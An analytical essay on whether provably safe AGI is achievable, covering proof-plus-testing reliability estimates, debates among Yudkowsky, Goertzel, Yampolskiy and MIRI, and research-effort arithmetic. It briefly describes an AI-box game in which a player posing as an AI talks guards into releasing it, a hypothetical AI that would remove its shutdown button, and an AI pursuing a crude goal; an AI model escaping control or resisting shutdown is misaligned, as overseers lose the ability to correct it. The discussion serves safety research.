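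*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem about finding and using such structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC also still needs a mathematical definition of the outcomes to avoid. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the programme "an ambitious bet".

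### Proving one part and estimating the rest

In the exchange with Mahoney, Wilson said that if a full proof turned out to be impossibly difficult, he would fall back on having developers prove constraints that narrow the range of possible behaviours. They would then calculate, perhaps with the help of experiments, that an AGI within those constraints would very probably stay Friendly. He still preferred a proof, partly because errors can compound as an AGI rewrites itself, and partly because he thought people make serious mistakes about probability even when they use the formal theory.

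The main advantage of a hybrid is that a proof can reduce what the tests have to show. Suppose engineers prove that no single mistake by the grid AGI can cut off more than 10,000 households. The operators may accept one such outage a year, and three years without one would show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher. If a mistake could instead black out the whole country, they might insist on less than one blackout in 10,000 years, which would take 30,000 years without a blackout to show. For the hybrid to work, the proof has to cover every route to a national blackout, including the automatic relays that can spread a failure from one line to the next.

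Proof and testing can also support each other when they address the same failure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that verification is evidence that software has no faults at all, which is different from evidence that it fails less often than some stated rate. Suppose a proof makes engineers 99% confident that a controller can never fail in a certain way, and the controller then runs for ten years without doing so. If it is flawed after all, let q be its chance of getting through any ten-year period. The probability that it is flawed, survives the first decade and fails in the second is

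0.01 × q × (1 − q) ≤ 0.0025,

because q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4. Given the clean first decade, which had at least a 99% chance of happening, the risk of a failure in the second is at most about one in 400. Without the proof, the rule of three would allow a rate of up to three failures per decade.

This calculation assumes that conditions stay the same and nobody changes the controller. An AGI that rewrites itself every week would never build up a ten-year record, unless the part the proof covers stayed fixed.

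### What AI companies offer

AI companies give only probabilistic assurance, not proof, that their strongest models are safe. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published reports on how they tested models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons, and for signs of deception. They also described attempts to get around their safeguards. The companies compare such results with thresholds they set themselves and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They usually argue either that a model can't cause a certain harm or that the safeguards are good enough to prevent it.

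The number of tests alone can't support such a judgement. If a company runs 100,000 realistic test conversations without a serious failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of three in 100,000. Across a billion conversations with the public, that bound would allow 30,000 serious failures. The company therefore has to argue that its tests concentrate on the most dangerous situations, that monitoring will catch what the tests miss, and that the model behaves the same way in public use as in testing. These arguments may be good, but they rest largely on expert judgement.

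Littlewood and Strigini criticised a similar practice in aviation, where they thought the standard for aircraft software required a very low probability of failure but accepted an insufficient method of certification because nobody could demonstrate that probability in practice. Aviation at least has decades of experience with similar aircraft, while an AI company may replace its strongest model within months. When nobody can show that a system meets the required level of safety, they thought people should either not deploy it or set a less stringent requirement, at least at first, and treat that as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

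## How hard to try before concluding it is impossible

People have a better excuse for accepting less than a proof of safety if such a proof is impossible. Yudkowsky thought that most of the people who told him it was impossible had barely looked for one.

### The case for a serious attempt

Yudkowsky (2006) made the argument in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter for a book on global catastrophes. It goes roughly like this:

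1. To say that nobody can do something is to make a claim about every approach that anyone has tried or ever will think of.
2. One approach that works is enough to refute such a claim.
3. The claim that Friendly AI is impossible in theory is especially broad. It covers every possible mind, including human minds, and some humans are nice and wish they were nicer.
4. Nobody is in a position to make so broad a claim without studying the problem in the best technical detail available.
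5. When a lot depends on the answer, a mistaken "impossible" is very costly.

People should closely study how to design provably safe AGI before concluding that it is impossible. The claim that it is impossible has been compared to saying that nobody can build a flying machine, get useful energy from nuclear reactions or fly to the Moon.

The third step does little for provable safety. Nice people show that nice minds can exist, but nobody has proved that any of them is safe. The first two steps also make universal claims sound harder to establish than they are. Turing's theorem covers every possible halting checker, and its proof takes a few lines. The argument does count against someone who is confident of impossibility without a theorem or a long search to support it, but it leaves open how long the search should be. Yudkowsky himself thought impossibility was less likely than a scenario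 in which the problem was solvable but "no one will get around to solving it in time".

Yudkowsky's 2008 essays explain why people give up too early. *On Doing the Impossible* argues that someone who is confused about a field looks for a way to solve its problems, finds none, and mistakes that confusion for a fact about the problems. A year or two of work might clear up the confusion, but people rarely spend a year on something they believe is impossible. In 1998 Yudkowsky told Brian Atkins, later the institute's founding funder, that a self-improving AI would take "a Manhattan Project and thirty years". A year or two later he thought a small organisation could make a start, and the institute grew out of that plan, which he now calls entirely wrong. So a problem can stop seeming impossible because someone has studied it or because they have found a bad idea.

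*Shut up and do the impossible!* describes a game in which Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a computer and another person played its guard. The first guards were sure that no argument could make them let the AI out, and had bet money on it. Yudkowsky persuaded the guards to let him out in the first three games but lost the next two. The guards' failure to imagine a persuasive argument was weak evidence that none existed.

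The same essay distinguishes trying to solve a problem from trying just to have tried, as when a person thinks for five minutes by the clock, finds nothing and feels entitled to stop. Yudkowsky also suggests that people who can state exactly why something is impossible are often close to a solution. The obstacle from Löb's theorem is a decent example. Once researchers knew which statement an AGI could not prove about its successor, they could look for designs that don't need to prove it.

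Muehlhauser is right that problems often look impossible just before a key insight, but impossible problems look that way too, so the appearance hardly helps to tell the two cases apart. In his exchange with Wang, he gave a better reason to try when he argued that Friendly AI research may be the only way to secure a good future. Wang replied that people who don't yet know how to build an AGI have no chance of knowing how to make one safe. If so, even serious early effort would be wasted. Muehlhauser pointed to open problems that don't require an AGI, such as working out what people want. The later results on self-trust support him at least in part, since nobody needed an AGI to prove them.

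### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy agrees that people should study the problem before they call it unsolvable, and he quotes Yudkowsky's passage with approval. But in The Hill's *I'm an AI expert* (2023), he writes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is unsolvable before they invest in solving it. Nobody has shown that people can control a highly capable AI even in principle, so he puts the burden of proof on those who say it can be done.

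Computer scientists often work on problems before knowing whether they can be solved. They spent decades on fast methods for recognising prime numbers before anyone knew whether a fast method that never errs existed, and three researchers found one in 2002. The usual way to show that a problem is solvable is to solve it, so requiring proof of solvability before work begins would stop most of the work that could produce that proof. Yampolskiy's own search for impossibility theorems is also work on a question whose answer he didn't know.

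His burden of proof makes much more sense for the decision to build an AGI. In research, a wrong guess wastes money and some people's careers, but an AGI built on the same guess could kill everyone. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, in Nautilus, argues that companies should have to show that their products are safe before releasing them. Yampolskiy also treats the missing proof as a warning against developing AGI. Mathematicians can still keep looking for a proof even if one accepts these arguments.

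The burden also depends on what people are claiming. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete control, defined as full predictability of an AI's actions together with total adherence to safety requirements, is unattainable. There is little point in trying to achieve both. But full predictability is an odd requirement, because the cap in `set_output` holds even though nobody can predict what the dispatcher will request.

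### The comparison with perpetual motion

*Designing for perpetual control* opens with a 2024 remark by Yampolskiy that AI developers want a "perpetual safety device", which would guarantee that every new version of a self-changing system is as safe as the last. He thinks this is like trying to build a perpetual motion machine, which physicists know is impossible.

*The Control Problem* (2023) compares AGI safety to problems that clever people spent decades on before they turned out to have no solution. David Hilbert wanted a complete and consistent set of axioms for mathematics, and thirty years into the project he declared, "We must know. We will know!" By then Gödel had already found his first incompleteness theorem. The essay grants that flight and the Moon landing also once seemed impossible, so history has examples for both sides and can't settle the question.

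Perpetual motion would violate the conservation of energy, a law that physicists have tested in every kind of machine, which is why Yudkowsky had excluded it from his advice. No known law makes a system less safe each time it changes. Friction always takes some energy out of a spinning wheel, but the chance of a bad rewrite can shrink from one version to the next, and rewrites don't weaken a cap that lies outside the part being rewritten.

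*The Control Problem* tries to supply the missing law. It defines AGI as machinery that learns and keeps itself running without people. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Parts wear out, so the machinery has to make new ones.
2. Parts whose side effects happen to help produce more such parts will become more common, whether or not any program plans this.
3. Making and running hardware requires conditions that would kill people. For example, silicon melts at above 1,400 °C.
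4. The machinery can detect and correct only a small fraction of its own effects on the world.
5. Over time, the environment will therefore drift outside the range in which people can live.

The fourth step is true of every control system. A thermostat can't track individual air molecules, but it keeps the room at 20 degrees because it only has to correct the average. *The Control Problem* recognises that what matters is whether possible control exceeds necessary control, but it gives no rates for the drift or the correction, and it deliberately leaves out formal reasoning. Its worry about machines that run the whole economy for centuries is plausible, but it is much weaker than a conservation law and has little bearing on claims about what one controller will do with one breaker.

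### What failed years can teach

Even without a law, a long record of failure should lower people's hopes. How far depends on how quickly they would have expected success. Let s be the initial probability that the problem is solvable, and let h be the chance that a solvable problem falls in any one year. By Bayes' rule, after n years without a solution,

P(solvable) = s(1 − h)ⁿ / (s(1 − h)ⁿ + 1 − s).

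If the problem starts with even odds of being solvable (s = 0.5) and researchers fail for 20 years, the updated odds depend on h, the chance of solving it in a given year if it is solvable. If h is 3%, a solvable problem has a 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54, chance of remaining unsolved that long, so the chance that the problem is solvable drops to 0.54/1.54, or about 35%. If h is only 0.5%, it drops to about 47%. In that case, 20 years of failure are almost no evidence of impossibility, because even a solvable problem would probably take at least a century.

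| Yearly chance of success if solvable | Chance it is solvable after 20 failed years | Chance of a solution in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 10% |
| 3% | 35% | 16% |
| 0.5% | 47% | 5% |

The last column is less encouraging for optimists. People who attribute the failures to the problem's extreme difficulty can still believe that a solution exists, but they should expect to wait a very long time for it. The bottom row combines the highest hope for a solution in principle with the lowest hope for one soon.

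This ignores what researchers learn in a failed year about whether they are making progress. In *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, Wilson (2005) answered the charge that the institute had only armchair speculation by saying that formal theories of this kind come from years of work on a series of precursors. Some precursors have appeared since, such as logical induction and the theorems about agents that have no motive to rewrite themselves. But we would expect precursors whether or not a solution exists. The people who designed perpetual motion machines, for example, presumably got better at making bearings.

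A more telling sign is whether the list of remaining problems gets shorter. *The Control Problem* asks whether two decades of study had made the whole problem look manageable or had mainly uncovered further sub-problems. In 2008, Yudkowsky reported a bit of both. Individual problems intimidated him less, but the total amount of work had grown because he kept moving things from his "impossible" list to his "to do" list. In the formula, newly discovered work is a reason to lower h, but only a weak reason to lower s.

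### How much work there has been

The calculation also assumes that people were working on the problem. A year in which three people think about it part-time is a weak test of whether it can be solved. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), Sotala called the Singularity Institute almost the only group working on a theory of Friendliness, "although with very few researchers".

The institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later had more money and a published research agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the agenda as work on the mathematical foundations of AGI. The agenda included decision theory and how to reason without knowing everything that follows from one's beliefs. In 2017 MIRI began what it called new research directions, and soon expected more from these than from its earlier work.

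MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reports that the institute's new research directions had made less concrete progress than expected and that it was scaling them back. Soares, then its executive director, wrote in *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* that these directions had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as the main effort. The institute was regrouping and looking for plans that might still work.

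MIRI scaled back its 2017 research directions but continued to support its older agenda on the foundations of agency on a smaller scale, so the cutback doesn't show that the people who had tried hardest gave up on proofs. Outsiders also can't learn much from the failure, because they can't see where the approach went wrong. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* notes that in 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of keeping much of its research private by default, to avoid spreading dangerous ideas.

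The total effort was small. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) cites a projected budget for that year of between $6.4 million and $7.4 million. If the institute had spent the higher figure every year from 2001 to 2020, the total would be $148 million, or 740 researcher-years at $200,000 each. The true number must be much lower, because the institute was tiny in its early years and spent some of its money on conferences and outreach. A rough but probably reasonable guess is an average of ten researchers, or 200 researcher-years. By comparison, the ATLAS experiment at the CERN physics laboratory has about 3,000 scientific authors. If they all worked full-time, they would put in 740 researcher-years in three months.

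Suppose that a solvable version of the problem would take 1,000 researcher-years on average, so that each researcher-year has a 0.1% chance of success. An initial 50% probability that the problem is solvable would then fall to 45% after 200 failed researcher-years and to 32% after 740. Other groups have since joined, including ARC and the teams that ARIA funds, but most of them work on narrower claims or on estimates. On this record, nobody can say that humanity has searched exhaustively for a provably safe AGI.

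More money might not have fixed this. Near the end of the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky imagined the Gates Foundation offering a hundred million dollars for the study of Friendly AI. He expected a thousand scientists to immediately rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant, producing "a mess of false solutions". He cited the rule that nobody does outstanding work without at least ten years of practice, and wanted multi-year grants for talented young scientists who were already interested. This reasonably explains why a new field can't grow quickly, but it also makes the argument for serious effort harder to act on, because researchers would have to start a decade before their work is needed.

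### Ten per cent of full safety

Time spent on proofs is time that researchers don't spend on something else. Sotala's post puts numbers on this. It compares a plan with a 10% chance of achieving full safety to a plan with a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety. The proof plan then has an expected value of

0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10,

and the stopgap plan has an expected value of

0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16.

On these figures, an organisation that can pursue only one plan should choose the stopgap.

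The ranking changes if researchers can try for a proof, fail, and still have time for the stopgap. Trying for the proof first is then worth

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.16 = 0.244.

They may not have time, of course. If a is the chance that the stopgap is still available after the proof plan fails, then trying for the proof first is better whenever

0.10 + 0.90 × a × 0.16 > 0.16,

which means that a must be above about 42%. Most of the disagreement about effort comes down to this number, though the people involved seldom put it that way. Someone who expects AGI in three years will think that a is close to zero.

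Sotala's post recommends working on both plans in parallel. Whether that helps depends on how much each one suffers from having half the people. If both chances of success halve, the combination is worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.08, or about 0.13, and the stopgap alone is better. If the chances fall only to 8% and 32%, because the easiest ideas come first, the combination is worth about 0.20. (Both figures assume that the two plans succeed or fail independently.)

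Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the stopgap's 40% chance of success was imaginary and the real chance was zero, a common objection to heuristics that nobody can explain. If he was right, the ranking would reverse, because the proof plan ranks higher in the calculation when the stopgap's chance of success is below 25%.

But the proof plan's 10% is a guess too, and Yudkowsky admitted in 2008 that he had no idea how to estimate the chance of solving Friendly AI. If the true figure is 1%, the proof plan is worth 0.01. Sotala's post adds that the proof may contain a mistake and that its implementation will involve compromises. A team that doesn't need a proof will also probably finish its AGI first, according to the post, and a safe design that comes second may never run.

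Where one more researcher should work also depends on what the others are working on. The post concedes that people building AGIs may be better placed to develop stopgaps, so the institute might do more good by sticking to the theory nobody else was working on. This argument still has some force, because AI companies now have their own reasons to pay for tests and monitoring.

Yudkowsky's practical advice applies whichever percentage is right. He told readers to isolate a sub-problem, solve it, and know that they had solved it. A team that does this has a useful result even if the larger project fails. For example, the proof that a filter never sends the wrong command is useful to people pursuing the stopgap.

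### Old problems that fell to AI

Estimates based on past failure assume that the yearly chance of success stays about the same, but a new tool can change it. In 2026, AI systems helped solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Laplace's rule of thumb estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far. It gives a problem that has been open for 80 years a 1 in 82 chance of being solved in the coming year, even if someone has just invented a better way to search for a solution.

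If AI speeds up research, past failure becomes a worse guide to impossibility, since it mainly shows what people could do without AI. For a researcher who thinks there is a 47% chance that provable safety is achievable, and that solvable problems of this kind are solved at a rate of 0.5% a year, the chance of a solution within five years is about 1%. If AI raises the yearly rate to 10%, that chance becomes 19%. Failure also becomes more informative. Five more years without a solution at the higher rate would lower the chance that the problem is solvable from 47% to 35%. Starting from even odds, 20 years of failure at a 3% rate would lower it to the same level.

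There are two reasons to be cautious about AI's successes. First, people hear more about the problems AI solves than the ones it fails on, so the successes alone don't show how far the yearly rate has risen. Second, an open problem in mathematics usually comes with a statement that a mathematician or a proof checker can compare with the answer. Some questions about provable safety have such a statement, for instance whether an agent of a specified type can approve a stronger successor, but nobody has written down what "Show that this system won't harm anyone" means. For that part of the problem, the 20 years of failure count for nearly as much as they did before.

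AI can also search for impossibility proofs. If it settles more questions either way, there is less excuse for announcing a verdict without a serious attempt, because an attempt takes much less effort. Sotala raised a similar possibility in a 2013 post, which said that if AI improved gradually, early systems might help people work out how to make later ones safe.

### Working to a deadline

The same progress also leaves less time to find a proof. Safety depends on the chance of finding one before somebody builds an AGI without it. For the earlier example of a problem that is 35% likely to be solvable and, if solvable, has a 3% chance of being solved each year, the chance of a solution is 5% within five years and 28% within 50. Delaying AGI by those 45 extra years would raise the chance of having a proof in time by 23 percentage points, even if safety research got no faster.

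This explains MIRI's later change of course better than a loss of faith in the mathematics would. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* says the field is very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announces that communication and policy are now its top priority. The institute had grown more pessimistic about solving the problem "in time" and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development long enough to find a realistic path. By December, MIRI (2024) described extinction as extremely likely unless governments made an international effort to suspend the research.

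Yudkowsky had earlier been pessimistic about this option, telling Horgan in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he couldn't see how any law he might reasonably decree would delay AI for very long, and that people would still be working to "an unknown deadline". His view on whether the problem is impossible changed much less. *The Control Problem* quotes him as saying in 2022 that researchers were not on course to solve it in practice and in time, and that he was not making the much stronger claim that it was impossible in principle. He had feared something close to this in 2006.

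An approaching deadline is a good reason to move people off a thirty-year programme, but it doesn't show that the programme's goal is impossible. People who think a proof won't arrive in time can still disagree about what to do next. Goertzel would go ahead with the best available odds, while MIRI and Yampolskiy would not build AGI.

### Rules for when to stop

In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, or attempts to square the circle, trisect the angle or double the cube. It had no proof that any of these was impossible, but it had seen many attempts fail and wanted to spend its time on other work. Its decision didn't stop anyone else from working on the problems. The Academy turned out to be right about all four, though the impossibility proofs for the angle and the cube came only in 1837, and the proof for the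 circle in 1882.

A researcher who follows Yudkowsky's argument strictly might stop only when there is an impossibility theorem whose axioms fit the case. This protects against giving up too early, but such a theorem may never come, even if nobody ever finds a solution. Under the same rule, the Academy would have kept reading angle trisections for another 62 years, until trisection was proved impossible.

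One could instead fix the amount of work in advance. Yudkowsky's "a year or five" is a sensible minimum for an individual who wants to know whether a problem only looked impossible at first sight, but it is much too short to conclude that the problem is impossible. If a solvable problem has a 3% chance of being solved each year, five failed years lower the probability that it is solvable only from 50% to 46%. A budget in researcher-years is better than one in calendar years, but any particular number will be somewhat arbitrary.

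Setting milestones uses more of the evidence. A team could commit to building, within three years, a learning controller that runs a simulated grid with ten substations and can approve a more capable successor by a machine-checked proof. If the team failed, it would stop or try something easier. MIRI did roughly this in 2020, when it compared three years of results with what it had expected and moved on. The danger is that a team will choose milestones it can reach, whether or not they bring it closer to provable safety.

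*The Control Problem* says that the funder Open Philanthropy had put tens of millions of dollars into research that assumes a solution exists, and suggests spending a few million, as a hedge, on trying to prove that none does. This is a good idea even for optimists, because a failed impossibility proof shows which assumption a safe design has to break, and a successful one would be the strongest argument against building an AGI that needs the guarantee.

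The most useful rule for allocating people and money is to compare the coming year's work on a proof with the best alternative. If the problem is 35% likely to be solvable and, if solvable, has a 3% chance of being solved each year, one more year of work has about a 1% chance of success. Suppose that a proof would remove the risk of catastrophe entirely. Researchers should then switch to another approach if it would reduce that risk by more than one percentage point. The size of the catastrophe affects both options equally, so it doesn't change the comparison. High stakes are therefore a reason to work hard on safety, but not a reason to favour proofs over the alternatives, which weakens the last step of Yudkowsky's argument.

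This rule is for deciding when to stop working on a claim, not for concluding that a proof is impossible, which still requires a theorem. Under the rule, almost nobody would currently work on outcome claims, which lack even a statement to prove, but a fair number of people would work on claims about filters, sandboxes and successors. Stopped work may also become worth restarting, because a new tool could raise the yearly chance of success from 0.5% to 10%. A team that stops should therefore publish the exact step where it got stuck, in a form that someone else can give to the next AI model.

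## How wanting to build or wanting to analyse shapes the judgement

Anyone deciding when to stop looking for a proof has to guess how likely another year of work is to succeed, and that guess may depend on what the person would rather be doing. Waiting for a guarantee could take decades, so someone eager to build an AGI has a motive to believe that guarantees are impossible. People who enjoy theory have a motive to believe that a proof is both necessary and achievable, because theory would then be some of the most important work in the world.

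### The "Scary Idea"

In October 2010, Goertzel wrote a blog post about his AGI project, OpenCog, and got a stream of hostile comments from people influenced by the Singularity Institute. Several said that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was equivalent to killing everyone. Goertzel responded with a post on what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. With no clear argument to respond to, he put one together from what he had heard and read:

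1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with only roughly human values could quickly lose its respect for them.
3. Beyond a certain level, an AGI is fairly likely to improve itself very fast (a "hard takeoff"), and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably Friendly design will very probably produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

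Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible. He thought human values were fairly robust, since they have changed so often, and he expected gradual progress towards the level needed for a hard takeoff. He had no strong view on the fourth premise, the only one that mentions proof. That premise comes close to restating the conclusion, while the other three are reasons to think AGI dangerous. Someone could accept those three and still think that good engineering without a proof would be enough.

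Goertzel wanted to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics by experiment, and work out a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technology. Wang similarly thought people would learn how to educate an AGI mostly by interacting with "baby AGIs". Both plans assume the early systems will be safe enough to learn from.

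Goertzel had obvious motives for this view. He ran an AGI company, and he believed AGI would cure diseases, so that giving it up over speculative fears would amount to "killing my grandma". But in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he said that he generally had "more fun theorizing" than working on practical projects, and that he pushed towards building AGI because he thought it mattered more. He had also looked for a provably safe design himself. He thought his own design, GOLEM, might lead to one, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. His doubts about provable safety came partly from that work.

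Wang's position has a gap that has little to do with motive. He held that nobody can guarantee how an AGI will turn out, and also that nobody had enough evidence to ask others to slow down. One reader of his exchange with Muehlhauser pointed out that the first claim is a reason not to spend money on Friendly AI, but if anything it is also a reason not to build an AGI.

### Yudkowsky's change of direction

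Yudkowsky once wanted to build too. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes realising in late 2002 that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have been disastrous if they had worked at all. He had known about the problem of Friendly AI for some time by then, and he gives two main reasons why he hadn't stopped sooner.

One was status. Other AGI researchers respected people who had code, or who at least claimed to need only funding. Anyone who said "I'm not ready to write code" lost standing, and Yudkowsky had absorbed the same attitude. The other was that he didn't feel on a gut level that his own mistake could kill everyone. He suspected that other AGI researchers didn't either, since they could easily imagine a rival's success in the headlines or running out of venture capital, but the deaths of six billion people weren't as real to them.

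In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky visited his company in 2000 and encouraged its staff to slow down and work on ethics, but also showed him Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky was developing. If that memory is accurate, Yudkowsky saw the case for others slowing down about two years before he stopped his own project.

Yudkowsky's account is good evidence that a wish to build can delay a judgement for years, since it doesn't flatter him. It is weaker evidence about anyone else, and he admits it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking. It also doesn't show that the arguments he used before 2002 were wrong. A commenter, apparently Shane Legg, objected that people who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and would probably finish after somebody else had built the first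 powerful AGI. The second objection reflects the fear of rivals that Yudkowsky had just described, but it could still be true.

### Choosing problems for their mathematics

The best evidence for the opposite suspicion comes from an October 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three critics: Holden Karnofsky, who co-directed the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. Karnofsky began by saying that he often told the other two critics how bad he thought MIRI's strategy was.

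In the transcript that MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky explained why the institute was working on the obstacle from Löb's theorem. The problem was "crisp and mathy", so other people could start on it, and they might learn something from it about how a system reasons about itself. He didn't think it was an especially important obstacle to AI, and thought the eventual theory of AI might never run into it. Muehlhauser's further reasons for technical research were that it attracted abler people than strategy research did and got more attention from academics.

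These are reasonable ways to start a field, but they could mislead its researchers. If they choose problems because they are mathematical, after ten years they will have many theorems and will find it easy to believe that the danger was mathematical all along. Steinhardt was much more excited about the different problem of how an AI could learn the goal people want it to have.

MIRI's later history counts against a simple version of the suspicion that people overrate proof because they enjoy the work. Such people would have found it easy to carry on, but MIRI turned to policy in 2024 because it thought the research would be too late. A reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change, but wondered whether staff who may have been recruited partly for their "optimism about solving alignment" could adapt.

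### What the critics knew and expected

None of the three critics at the 2013 meeting was running an AGI project, yet they doubted the need for early proofs much as builders do. Amodei asked whether the complexity of a general AI meant that people should try harder for formal guarantees or think in more statistical terms. Steinhardt preferred statistics, and MIRI (2014) records his view that logical approaches were unlikely to scale to human-level AI in a list of disagreements that all five participants approved.

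Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and became its chief executive. He had expressed his doubts eight years before the company existed, so the company can't have caused them. People's views of the danger may often influence whether they work on AI, with those who think it is manageable more likely to do so. Builders would then be more optimistic than analysts even if nobody's wishes had distorted their reasoning.

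People also learn different things from different work. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said of neural networks, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt, who worked in machine learning, told him they were the hottest thing around. Yudkowsky also said that people first find an algorithm that performs well, then try to understand it, and if that is hard, give up and use it anyway. Steinhardt thought finding an algorithm and understanding it went more closely together, but the large networks of the following decade fit Yudkowsky's description better.

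Experience can also be good evidence about a question other than the one at issue. In *Is AI scary?* (2013), the AI researcher Eyal Dechter responded to warnings about machines smarter than people with "I'm not remotely worried about this", and introduced himself as someone who had been toiling for many months on an AI algorithm. His struggles were decent evidence that AGI wasn't close in 2013, but not much evidence about what would happen once somebody succeeded.

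The deepest disagreement at the meeting was about how AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky said he trusted the guarantees that statistics actually provide, but thought the first run of a superintelligence would differ too much from the tests for those guarantees to cover it.

In his example, an AI makes people happy in every test, but its actual goal is smiling faces, and making people happy is the only way it has of getting them. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiley faces directly, it covers the world with them. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible because an AI that could make people smile would need a detailed understanding of them, and it seemed strange for such an AI to have so crude a goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness, and that the programmers would have made the mistake. An AI can notice a false belief when its predictions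 fail, but no similar failure would correct its goal.

Karnofsky rejected early theory because he thought making an AGI safe was so hard that people had practically no chance without much better AI tools to help them. He thought the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI", so working on pure theory in 2013 seemed odd to him. Yudkowsky feared that once such tools existed, there might be no time left to use them. He would have been much more hopeful if he had expected a series of gradually larger AI disasters that people could learn from.

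A person can believe that AGI will arrive gradually, or that it will arrive in a jump, without wanting to build anything. If it arrives gradually, people can learn a lot about each version from experiments on the one before, and they can wait for a proof or do without one. If it arrives in a jump, they will learn little from the last tests before the jump, and a proof from the code could be worth years of delay.

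The participants sometimes had different theorems in mind as well. Yudkowsky proposed designing an AI that keeps its shutdown button when it modifies itself. Steinhardt suggested a program that runs any algorithm but stops within 1,000 steps if a certain input becomes 1. Yudkowsky found this uninteresting because it was a fact about the machine, and an intelligent agent would build itself a new one as soon as it could. He wanted a design claim, that the agent would have no reason to remove the button, rather than Steinhardt's claim about behaviour. According to notes of a later conversation (MIRI, 2014), Steinhardt said that differences in culture and communication were perhaps a bigger barrier between MIRI and other researchers than the length of its arguments.

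### Studies of the disagreement

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for where people's arguments about AI risk diverge. They used language models to extract arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and 2026, and to sort the premises into types. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They compared 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments and classified 82% as real contradictions. For each contradiction, they looked for a root disagreement, one that would remain even if the two sides settled all the others.

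| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two sides mostly disagreed about how AI works and what will happen, and much less about present facts or what would be good. One of the pairs was Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then led AI research at Meta. Both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether people could recover from its failures.

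This fits the idea that people have different models of how AGI will arrive, but it doesn't rule out that motives also shape their views. Someone who wants to build an AGI is much more likely to find reasons to expect slow progress than to say that extinction would be fine, so their motive would appear in the data as a forecast. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers argue as they do, and they studied what people said on a podcast, which may differ from what they think in private.

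They also point to an earlier project in which opposing experts discussed the risk for months and barely converged. This was probably the Forecasting Research Institute's study with 22 participants. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were skilled general forecasters, so a wish to build AGI can hardly explain their view.

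AI researchers disagree with each other too. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many people whose careers depend on AI progress therefore take the danger seriously.

Some of the others may not know the arguments. In a survey of 111 AI experts published in 2025, Severin Field found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Reading more might make them worry more, or they may not read about the danger because they find it implausible. When Muehlhauser cited Nick Bostrom's paper on instrumental convergence,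 Wang replied that he couldn't access it but guessed that it relied on additional assumptions. Steinhardt had only skimmed MIRI's main paper on the Löb problem.

### Trying something and stopping others

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Goertzel concluded that on both sides "the strings of reason are pulled by the puppet-master of intuition". The institute's researchers felt strongly that AGI would kill everyone, but he thought their arguments showed only that it plausibly might. He felt just as strongly that OpenCog could become a benevolent AGI if people raised it well, but admitted he could argue only that this was plausible.

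He then pointed out that in modern democratic societies, a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, even a large one, but getting somebody else's project banned takes either an extremely strong argument or a lot of public hysteria. His intuition was therefore enough for his purposes, but the institute would need more than its own intuition if it wanted to halt AGI development.

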